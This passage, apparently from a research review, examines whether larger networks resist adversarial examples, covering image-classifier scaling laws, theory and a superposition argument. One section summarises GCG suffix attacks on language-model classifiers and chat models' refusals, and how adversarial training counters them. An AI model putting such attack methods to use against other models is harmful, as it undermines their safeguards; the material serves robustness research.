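Larger networks also take more computing power to train, and researchers often give them more data, so a comparison of record-holders doesn't isolate the effect of size. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data separately. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from generative models of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

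loss ≈ E + A/p^α + B/n^β

E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E and B depend on image quality. The term A/p^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, and B/n^β is the loss due to limited data. A network with p parameters can't get below a loss of E + A/p^α, no matter how much data it has. In this sense, greater robustness does eventually require a larger network. But limited data also keeps the loss above E + B/n^β, however large the network is.

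When the artificial images are good, α and β are nearly equal, so the network and the dataset should grow together. With 100 times as much computing power, the best choice is a network about 9 times as large and a dataset about 11 times as large. Poor images are less useful, so when the images are poor, more of the computing power should go into network size.

The formula also implied that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computing power used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same computing power and more images. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy, against 70.7% for the larger network. They also estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more computing power. Using more computing power, they then set a new record of 73.7% with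 a network of roughly 365 million parameters.

In many of these runs, the network had fewer parameters than training images and saw nearly every image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorize wrong labels. The universal law's bound applies only to networks that fit label noise, yet larger networks still had a lower loss. In these experiments, at least, the benefit of size probably comes from something other than the need for extra parameters to fit noise smoothly.

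The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited size and perfect data. To find out why, three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network had misclassified. Their average accuracy was also about 90%, if they are credited with every image the network classified correctly. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. Some clearly showed an object of another class, so the network's answer was arguably right. These images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the true label has changed. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%. Three people is a very small sample, but a budget of 8/255 evidently lets an attacker change what some of these tiny images show.

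According to the formula, reaching 90% by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. If the best size keeps growing at the fitted rate, the network would need around 6 trillion parameters. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it suggests that increasing size is a very inefficient way to improve robustness with current methods.

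In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues collect published networks and test them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The collection includes three training recipes that researchers used for networks of two very different sizes, which allows a simple check of these conclusions. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Training recipe | 36 million parameters | 267 million parameters |
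|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs (2020) | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Generated images (2021) | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| Better generated images (2023) | 67.3% | 70.7% |

In each comparison, a network more than seven times as large was about 3 points more robust. But the small network from 2023 was more robust than either of the large ones from 2020 and 2021, because better data and training made up for its smaller size.

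### Robust networks for ImageNet

The best CIFAR-10 network in the collection is still the one from 2024 with 73.7%. The best ImageNet entry has a robust accuracy of 59.7% at a budget of 4/255. It is a Swin-L, a type of vision transformer, with roughly 200 million parameters, about a fiftieth of Bubeck and Sellke's lowest prediction of 10 billion. Its accuracy shows that a network with far fewer than 10 billion parameters can resist these attacks on most ImageNet photographs, but doesn't test whether 10 billion would be enough.

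Size has a clearer effect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The collection includes four sizes of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, all trained with the same method. Robust accuracy rises from 49.5% for the smallest, with about 30 million parameters, to 57.7% for the largest, with about 200 million. Clean accuracy rises about half as much, from 72.7% to 77.0%. Design and training also matter. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 is about as large as the smallest ConvNeXt, but its robust accuracy is only 35.0%.

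Without adversarial training, larger networks can still cope much better with random damage to an image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes results for four sizes of DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on 142 million images. On photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, the failure rate fell from 28.3% for the smallest model to 9.6% for the largest. Resisting random damage is much easier than resisting an attacker who chooses the worst change. A normally trained ResNet-50 in RobustBench has a robust accuracy of zero.

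### Language models

Attacks on language models usually add text to the input instead of moving it by a small distance. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mainly used an attack called GCG, which adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and uses gradients to choose the most harmful ones. The attack's budget is therefore a number of tokens rather than a distance, so bounds on the Lipschitz constant don't apply directly.

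Howe and colleagues turned Pythia language models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so that a less accurate model would not automatically look less robust.

Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the task was to tell whether a film review was positive, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, but less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to judge which of two words was longer. Results were also mixed for Qwen2.5, a newer family of models. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but they had already had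 safety training.

Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the successful and unsuccessful attack texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round required more. Models that were more robust at the start remained so, but their advantage did not grow.

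Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured the trade-off using the public data from these experiments, and wrote the analysis plan before looking at the results. For spam detection, he calculated how much adversarial training each model needed before the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The models had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and all 16 training runs reached the target. With parameter count p, the compute needed grew as p^0.60, or about 33-fold over the whole range, while the number of training examples needed fell as p^−0.42, to about a twelfth. The training schedule also changed with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, so the exponents describe this procedure.

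The spam task showed no sign of a minimum size for robustness, unlike the MNIST experiment, in which small networks failed completely. This is possibly because the language models could already do the task before adversarial training began, and the training attacks became stronger only gradually. The spam task also has only two classes, and even the smallest model was 98% accurate on unaltered texts.

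Larger models had an advantage when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist adversarial tokens added at the end of a text, then tested them with tokens inserted 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, models of every size remained vulnerable.

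Attackers can also use more computing power. At every model size tested, when defenders doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, attackers could keep the same success rate with less than double their own. But for a given amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computing power to attack. If this trend continues, Howe and colleagues expect that attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. Defenders can also use more computing power without making the model larger. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that suitably trained models can become more robust when they use more computation to answer each query.

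## Is a larger network robust because it is larger?

The universal law is a lower bound on steepness. It rules out small networks that fit noisy labels smoothly, but a large network can still fit the same labels as steeply as a small one, depending on its design and training. Bubeck and Sellke expect that a version of the law without label noise would have to account for how networks learn, not only which functions they can represent.

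### Two simplified networks

In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) calculated how robust two simplified networks become as they grow. In both, gradient descent minimizes the squared error and fits the training data perfectly.

A random-feature model is a two-layer network with fixed, random first-layer weights. Training adjusts only the k output weights, so p = k. A tangent-kernel model replaces a two-layer network with its linear approximation around the random starting weights. This approximation is accurate for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. In the version studied here, training adjusts the first-layer weights, so p = kd.

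Bombari and colleagues measure the slope at a new input x, multiplied by the input's length:

sensitivity = ‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x)‖

If the sensitivity is 20, an attack 1% as long as the input can change the output by about 0.2. A robust model's sensitivity should stay of order 1 as n and d grow.

For random features, they proved that the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however large k is. The proof requires that the labels are noisy, that k is much larger than n and d, and that the activation function has a non-zero average slope over Gaussian inputs. It also requires n to be well below d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for MNIST-sized images, so the theorem doesn't cover MNIST's full training set.

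Extra neurons don't help because their effects cancel. The trained model's slope at a new input depends on what Bombari and colleagues call the interaction matrix, which measures how the neurons' slopes at that input line up with their outputs on the training data. It also depends on the inverse of the kernel, a table of how similar the neurons' outputs are for each pair of training inputs. The interaction matrix and the kernel are both sums over the k neurons and grow in proportion to k. Because the kernel is inverted, the two factors of k cancel.

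The average slope matters because when it is non-zero, the activation is partly linear. Part of the model is then a linear function of the input, which has only d coefficients no matter how many neurons produce it. The slopes of x² on either side of zero cancel, so its average slope is zero and the main term of the interaction matrix vanishes. The function tanh rises everywhere, so its average slope is positive. The average slope of a ReLU is 1/2, although the theorem requires a smoother activation.

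For tangent-kernel models with an even activation, meaning one that gives the same output for u and −u, Bombari and colleagues proved an upper limit on the sensitivity. Once k is at least of order n, it is at most of order

log k · √(nd/p)

This matches the universal law up to the logarithm, so about nd parameters are both necessary and sufficient here. But the proof also requires k to be at most of order d, so in this robust range the training set can't be much larger than the input dimension. With fewer neurons than training points, the upper limit rises to about n/k, as it did for the networks that Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj built by hand. Sensitivity here is also the slope at typical new inputs, whereas the universal law concerns the steepest slope anywhere.

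The two theorems differ in both the activation and the model, so they don't show which is responsible. In the accompanying experiments, which tested tanh and x² in both models with 400 to 1,600 training points, the activation determined whether a larger model became more robust. On Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, sensitivity kept falling with size for x² but levelled off for tanh, in both models. In the tangent-kernel model, tanh levelled off at about ten times the value for x². The contrast was similar on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

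### Ordinary training can miss robust networks

The weights of real networks can move far from where they start during training. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks in which training adjusts every weight. They assumed training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) with either the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or the similar exponential loss.

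With these losses, the weights keep growing after the network has classified every training point correctly. Earlier work had proved that their direction approaches a candidate solution of the following problem:

minimize the sum of squared weights and biases, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 at every training point

The limit satisfies the conditions that any optimal solution must meet, but it may not be optimal itself. Training favours small weights. These make a linear classifier more robust, because the smallest weights give the widest margin between the boundary and the data, but they can make a ReLU network less robust.

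For example, take d inputs of length √d, each along its own axis, and label half of them +1 and half −1. Two networks with one neuron per input both fit these labels exactly when each neuron's output is multiplied by the label of its input:

- neuron j = ReLU(2x_j · x/d − 1)
- neuron j = ReLU(x_j · x/d)

In 784 dimensions, each input has length 28. The negative bias in the first network keeps all the other neurons off near a training point, and no change shorter than 14 can flip the answer. In the second network, all the other neurons are exactly at the point of switching on. An attacker can slightly activate all 392 neurons of the opposite label at once, and a change of length 2.8 is enough to flip the answer. The networks are the same size, but the second has smaller weights and no biases, so it does better on the problem above.

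Vardi and colleagues proved a similar result for networks of every width. If the training points are nearly perpendicular and neither label is rare, a single change of length about √(d/n), added or subtracted depending on the label, flips the network's answer on every training point. Yet some networks with one neuron per training point can withstand changes of order √d.

The theorem covers only small training sets. In d dimensions, it allows up to about d/3 points if they are exactly perpendicular. Random points overlap a little, so it allows fewer than ten of them in 784 dimensions. The experiments used much larger training sets, with networks of width 1,000 trained on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, for d from 100 to 1,000. In every case, one small change to the inputs flipped the network's answers for all the points closest to the decision boundary, which were at least 92%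 of the training set.

When n = d, increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 barely changed the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network. For d = 1,000, the widest network has about 8 million parameters, eight times nd. The universal law no longer rules out a smooth fit at that size, but training still didn't produce one.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and much larger training sets. Their inputs form q clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and every input in a cluster has the same label. Given at least q(ln d)² training examples, a two-layer network of any width that reaches a low enough training loss converges to one that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But if each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters, a change of length about √(d/q) to an input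 flips the network's answer in most cases. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

Near any given input, the robust network responds only to the direction of one cluster, while the trained network responds to all q directions. An attacker can therefore make a small push along each direction. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, q pushes of equal size have a total length only √q times that of one push. With 100 clusters, this makes the attack about ten times more efficient. When the clusters are tight, even a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is far more robust than the trained network.

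There is no label noise in this setting, and the fragile networks generalize well, so overfitting can't explain their fragility. The results are limited to two-layer networks and to ordinary training, in which nothing rewards robustness. They also don't describe all ordinary training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *The Price of Robustness*, the decision boundaries of networks with four or more hidden layers moved further from the data as the networks became wider, up to a point.

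### Size can hurt adversarial training

Even with adversarial training, which rewards robustness, a larger model can end up less robust. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived an exact formula for the robust error of an adversarially trained random-feature model. The inputs are Gaussian, and each label is β · x plus noise, where β is an unknown vector of length 1. The attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to r. The formula holds in the limit where n, d and k grow in fixed proportion, but it closely matched simulations with d = 100 and n = 300.

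The largest models had the lowest error without attacks, but often not with them. For n = 3d, no label noise and r up to 0.5, the robust error was lowest at some finite k above n and then rose. In one setting, with r = 0.1 and 100 or more training points per dimension, the error rose with every increase in size. With r = 1 or more, the error rose to a peak and then fell, but at every size it was higher than that of a model that always predicts zero.

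The result for strong attacks is less surprising than it sounds, because an attack of size 1 can change β · x by 1, a full standard deviation of the correct answer. Without noise, even the true function β · x then has a robust error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. Attacks like these change the right answer, so the results for r = 0.1 are more relevant.

Hassani and Javanmard reconcile their findings with the universal law by noting that a small model can be smooth if it has some training error. Their models also have far fewer than nd parameters, since k grows only in proportion to n. They use a ReLU shifted downwards as the activation. Its average slope is not zero, so the result of Bombari and colleagues suggests that a random-feature model of this kind would remain sensitive at any size.

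### Width and depth in theory

If only the sizes of the weights are limited, the universal law's lower bound shrinks with the square root of the number of layers, because each later layer may amplify a change to a weight in an early layer. If the total factor by which the layers can stretch distances is also limited to B, log B replaces the number of layers in the bound.

In a network with 100 layers that each stretch distances by at most 5%, B is 131, and the bound falls by a factor of only 2.2 instead of 10. If every layer can double distances, the factor is 8.3, and depth matters almost as much as before. Depth therefore stops affecting the bound only when most layers hardly stretch their inputs.

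Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, approached the question from the other side, with upper limits on how much a network's output changes. Their limits depend on width, depth and the size of the random starting weights. For networks in which training barely moves the weights, and with the common "He" starting weights, the average change in output per unit of input change is at most of order

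√(H³w/d) · exp(−w/H³) + √(c/d)

where H is the number of layers, w is their width and c is the number of outputs. The first term rises with width and then falls. For ten layers, it peaks at a width of 500 and is negligible by 10,000, leaving out constants. Earlier bounds of this kind had grown without limit as networks became wider.

Depth makes this limit worse, but it has the opposite effect with the older "LeCun" starting weights, which have half the variance. Each layer after the second then multiplies the limit by 1/√2, which gives a factor of 1/16 for ten layers. However, the signal passing through the network shrinks too, and making all of a classifier's scores smaller doesn't make its answers harder to change. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks with these starting weights are also difficult to train.

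They tested fully connected networks on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and between two and ten layers. At every depth, the average change first rose with width and then fell. Adding layers increased the average change under He initialization and reduced it under LeCun initialization, as their theory predicted.

These results are all about random changes to the input. In 784 dimensions, a random change is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the output changes fastest, so on average it affects the output only about 1/35 as much as the worst change of the same length. A network can therefore become more stable against random changes without becoming more robust to an attacker.

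### Wider networks need different training

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that wider networks can be less stable even as their robust accuracy rises. They call a network stable on an image if no change within the budget alters its answer, whether or not that answer is right. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the network is both stable and correct.

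They trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty for giving different answers to the original and attacked images. Researchers had usually chosen λ = 6 after tuning it on a small network. They attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The first three rows of the table use λ = 6, and the others use the λ that gave each network its highest robust accuracy.

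| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stable images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

With λ fixed at 6, the share of stable images fell steadily as the network widened, and the widest network was no more robust than the one half as wide. With λ tuned for each width, robust accuracy rose with every increase in width, but the share of stable images stayed at about 72%. The wider networks were more robust because they classified more images correctly, not because their answers were harder to change. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so the widest network had roughly 100 times as many parameters as the narrowest, for a gain of 8.4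 points in robust accuracy.

The strength of the penalty mattered even more in a generalized version of Mądry and colleagues' training. Doubling the weight on the robust part of the loss raised the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8% but slightly lowered the narrowest network's. Using the same training settings for all sizes can therefore underestimate the benefit of width.

Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a proof that, in very wide networks, the local slope of the loss is at most of order √(width × depth). This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the loss is steeper in wider networks. Their measurements give more direct support, because the maximum slopes they found during adversarial training were generally larger in wider networks.

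### Where the parameters are

Two research groups, led by different people named Huang, studied the shape of adversarially trained networks. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from the same kind of 34-layer network, with a width factor of 10. It has three stages of five blocks each, and each block has two convolutional layers. They varied the number of blocks in each stage independently, using 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with the same method.

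Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points, depending on how many blocks were in each stage. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It had 22.2 million parameters and a robust accuracy of about 54%. The original network had twice as many parameters and ranked 45th.

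Reducing width had a similar effect. When the researchers kept five blocks per stage but cut the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4, the network also reached about 54%, with 17.1 million parameters. Cutting that factor further to 2 reduced robustness, as did removing blocks from either of the first two stages. Choosing the best of 125 networks by accuracy on the same test images exaggerates its lead, but the changes to single stages support the same conclusion.

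Huang, Wang and colleagues suggest that extra capacity helps a network fit attacked images but also makes it steeper. They support this by showing that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grows with width and depth. The bound applies to networks with random weights, so it doesn't establish that the larger trained networks were steeper. It also doesn't explain why the last stage should differ from the first two.

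In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. For a fixed amount of computation per image, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. The best results came at a 7:3 ratio of depth (measured in blocks) to width (measured by a width factor). The standard 34-layer network, with five blocks per stage and a width factor of 10, is far wider for its depth.

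This comparison matches networks on computation, not on the number of parameters. Networks built by the new rule had about half as many parameters as the standard ones and were still about 2 points more robust. In these networks, a block in the last stage takes about as much computation as one in the first but has many more parameters. Halving the parameters without reducing the computation therefore probably means reducing the capacity of the last stage, a change Huang, Wang and colleagues had already found helpful. Some of the gain may come from this change rather than from depth, which matters to anyone using the result as evidence against superposition.

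Huang, Lu and colleagues also changed the design of the blocks while keeping size and computation almost constant. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD rose from 56.8% with a standard block (267 million parameters) to 60.5% with their final design (270 million parameters). On CIFAR-100, the same change raised robust accuracy from 29.8% to 33.9%. In the RobustBench comparisons, making a network seven times bigger produced gains of about the same size.

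More than half of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from splitting each convolution into several smaller ones that feed into one another. Another point came from a component called squeeze-and-excitation, which strengthens or weakens whole groups of activations depending on the image. In its usual form, this component made adversarially trained networks less robust, and it helped only with an added connection that bypasses it.

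*Robust Principles* (2023) also recommends squeeze-and-excitation and smooth activation functions. Huang, Lu and colleagues had found that the benefit of smooth activation functions depends on the dataset and the training settings. The paper identifies a best range of depth and width combinations, and following its recommendations improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

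## How could superposition make robustness cost width?

Superposition may explain what goes wrong inside a layer that is too narrow to be robust, because a narrow layer forces its features to overlap and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. The theorems deal with the number of functions and parameters, and the experiments measure accuracy, so neither describes what goes wrong inside the layer.

### Many small overlaps

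Elhage and colleagues made this argument with the small networks they had used to demonstrate superposition. Each network's input is a list of F feature strengths, most of them zero. The network is trained to compress the list into m dimensions and then reconstruct it, reading each feature along the direction used to store it. Before the bias and the ReLU, each readout is a sum of all F strengths, with each strength weighted by the dot product of its feature's direction and the direction being read.

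Without superposition, the weights for the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so its readout depends on that feature alone. With superposition, they are more like (1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, …). The small weights do little harm on natural inputs, but an attacker can slightly raise every other feature with a positive weight and slightly lower every one with a negative weight. With 99 other features and weights of ±0.2, changing each by 0.01 shifts the first feature's readout by about 0.2, although the feature itself has not changed. This attack has an ℓ2 length of only 0.1. Without superposition, an attack of that length could shift the readout by at most 0.1, and only by changing the feature itself.

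Training can make these overlaps hard to notice. The toy networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, so the overlaps were mostly between features that rarely do. In an image classifier, for example, fur, ears and eyes might not interfere with one another, but fur might interfere with windows and doors. Natural photographs would seldom reveal this interference.

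Unlike the universal law, this argument involves no label noise. More data would not remove the weakness, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, when features are sparse, a network trained on unlimited data still does best by using superposition.

### The experiment and its prediction

To test the idea, Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's ℓ2 length. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly when features were very sparse, because the ReLUs then output zero 99% of the time, which leaves no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly, a change parallel to that feature's weight vector, and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

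They also briefly tried adversarial training, attacking a random feature each time. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks of 80% of the input's length, which they considered unreasonably large.

These attacks changed the features themselves, and the networks only had to reconstruct their input. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, because there are compelling explanations that don't involve it. They noted that several known facts would follow if it contributed a lot. For instance, robust networks would be easier to interpret, and attacks might transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. Robust networks would also perform worse, because they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features.

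This last prediction assumes a fixed width. A network that has to keep all its features could instead spread them over more dimensions. The increase in width might be large, since Elhage and colleagues think a network with superposition probably performs as well as a considerably wider one without it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use the same idea to explain why adversarial training takes so many resources and lowers clean accuracy. Superposition increases a network's capacity, the number of features it can represent at a given width. If robustness requires less superposition, adversarial training reduces that capacity. They argue that this trade-off is unavoidable if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They also suggest, as intuition, not proof, that ordinary training minimizes the average interference while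 adversarial training minimizes the worst case.

Making a layer wider does not by itself reduce the overlaps. In toy networks with far more features available than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. The number of features per dimension stayed the same, so the vulnerability presumably did too. Extra width helps only if the network has few useful features left to add, or if training penalizes interference. On this account, robustness would require both adversarial training and extra width.

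Extra width doesn't always require more computation, either. Mixture-of-experts networks run only some of their neurons on each input, so they can have many more neurons for a similar amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues expect such networks to use less superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, found no direct test of that prediction.

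### The minimum width for a given gain

For a layer with linear readouts, a standard inequality quantifies exactly how much width robustness requires. Lloyd Welch published it in 1974 for designing communication signals that interfere with one another as little as possible, and *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives a short geometric proof. The application to attacks below is new and does not come from any of these papers.

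Let the F feature directions have length 1, and let G be the F × F matrix of their dot products:

G_ij = v_i · v_j

The readout of feature j is the dot product of row j of G with the list of feature strengths. If an attacker changes that list by a vector δ of length at most r, the readout changes by the dot product of row j with δ, which is at most r times the length of row j. The attacker reaches this maximum with a δ of length r parallel to the row. The length of row j, called the gain of feature j, is therefore the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an attack on that feature. Without superposition, each row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every gain is 1.

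The average gain depends on the eigenvalues of G:

- The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its trace, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, is F.
- The directions lie in m dimensions, so G has rank at most m. At most m of its eigenvalues are non-zero, and none is negative.
- If m numbers add up to F, their squares add up to at least F²/m, with equality when all the numbers are the same.
- The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries of G, which is also the sum of its squared row lengths.

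Dividing by the number of rows shows that the average squared row length is at least F/m. Hence

root-mean-square gain ≥ √(F/m)

Evenly spread directions attain this minimum. In the triangle of three features in a plane, each row contains 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so its squared length is 3/2. For the pentagon it is 5/2. A feature's gain also equals 1 divided by the square root of its capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, so a feature with a quarter of a dimension to itself has a gain of 2.

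With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the gain is at least √5, or about 2.24. Random directions are only slightly worse, with a typical gain of 2.44. If the directions are evenly spread, the best attack changes the target feature by 0.45r and each of the others by about 0.09r. Together, the other 99 features cause four fifths of the change in the readout.

An attacker who wants to leave the target feature unchanged can perturb only the other features. This removes the diagonal 1 from each row, so the minimum root-mean-square gain becomes √(F/m − 1). The table gives both minimums for 100 features.

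| Dimensions m | Features per dimension | Minimum gain | Minimum gain from the other features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the minimum gain from 2.24 to 1.12 requires four times the width, or 80 dimensions instead of 20. If two neighbouring layers both become four times as wide, the number of weights between them grows sixteenfold. A layer that stays at 20 dimensions can have a gain of 1.12 only if it represents at most 25 features. In this example, the prediction of Elhage and colleagues means that a robust layer must drop three quarters of its features or become four times as wide. Widening the layer beyond 100 dimensions does not lower the minimum further, because every feature can already have its own dimension.

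The bound may also explain why vulnerability in the toy networks tracked the number of features per dimension, F/m, rather than its square root. Those networks were trained to minimize squared error, and the squared error that an attack can cause in one linear readout grows at least in proportion to F/m. The square root in the bound resembles the one in the universal law, √(nd/p), but it comes from the geometry of the directions rather than from fitting noisy labels.

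Reading features along different directions from those that stored them does not avoid the bound if the readout is linear and returns every feature at full strength. Its matrix of weights still has a trace of F and a rank of at most m, so the same proof works with singular values in place of eigenvalues. Shi and colleagues show that for evenly spread directions and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear readout has an average squared error smaller by a factor of F/m, or 5 in this example. But that readout is the one along the storage directions multiplied by m/F. It reduces the true signal and the interference to a fifth of their strength, so the attack is as strong as before relative to the signal.

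### Where the bound may not apply

Real networks are not linear. A ReLU with a negative bias filters out some interference, although the bias also weakens true signals. The linear formula doesn't capture how a threshold can block small attacks completely. Suppose a feature counts as present only if its readout is above 0.5. Without superposition, an attack must have length 0.5 to make an absent feature appear. With a gain of 2.24, a length of 0.22 is enough, and smaller attacks have no effect on absent features.

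Gorton and Lewis point out that a negative bias works only while the total interference stays limited, and an attacker can coordinate many negligible changes so that their sum exceeds the bias. The damage may also grow from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer are inputs to the next.

The arrangement of the features matters too, especially if their strengths cannot be negative. In the triangle, all the overlaps are negative, so raising the second and third features can hide the first when it is present but cannot make it appear when it is absent. The formula gives the same gain of 1.22 in both cases.

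The bound is also an average over all features, so a network may be able to protect the most important ones. A layer with 20 dimensions could give 10 important features one dimension each and represent the other 90 in the remaining 10 dimensions. The important features would have a gain of 1, and the others a typical gain of at least 3. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in their toy networks, where superposition affected the less important features first. A classifier with only ten classes might therefore protect the features that determine its answer without becoming wider, unless those features depend on others that share dimensions in earlier layers.

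F is the number of features the layer represents. A narrow network can always lower its gain without adding width by dropping some features, but it then loses accuracy. The loss may be small if those features contributed little. The bound requires a wider layer only when the task needs all F features.

The most serious limitation is that real attackers change pixels, not features. Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best ℓ2 attack when a linear encoder E turns the input into the layer's state and each class has its own readout direction w. To raise the target class's score relative to the original class's, the attacker should change the input in the direction

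Eᵀ(w_target − w_original)

The readout directions determine which change in the layer's activations is most harmful, and the encoder determines which change to the pixels produces it and how large that pixel change has to be.

The gain of √(F/m) arises when features enter the layer, where many small changes combine into one long movement. A readout along a direction of length 1 can't change by more than the distance the layer moves. So if the earlier layers never turn a pixel change of length r into a movement longer than r, no such readout changes by more than r, however many features share the layer. Crowding could still do harm in another way, for example by leaving less space between the layer's states for different classes. Conversely, a steep encoder can make a network fragile even if none of its features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from their later experiments that superposition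 is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it.

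## What do experiments that vary width and superposition show?

If superposition makes narrow networks fragile, widening a layer should make a network more robust by reducing the overlap between its features. This happened in a synthetic task designed to test the idea, but in an image classifier, widening the last layer reduced the overlap and hardly changed robust accuracy. Some adversarially trained networks also have more features than ordinary networks of the same width, which the superposition account does not predict.

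### Widening a layer in a synthetic task

Stevinson and colleagues used a synthetic task in which they could calculate an input's true class exactly, even after an attack. Each class has its own group of numbers in the input. Most of the numbers are zero, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. If the totals for three classes are 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the correct answer is class 1. An attack on this input succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while class 1 still has the largest total.

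The network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes a score for each of the F classes. Both steps are linear. Each class is a feature with its own direction.

When m equalled F, the network gave the classes perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget tested. This is expected, because such a network can use the totals as its scores, and its answer then changes only when the true class changes.

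Stevinson and colleagues also trained networks of two widths, with up to four classes per dimension. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy against attacks of size 0.2, with the number of classes in brackets.

| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
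| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

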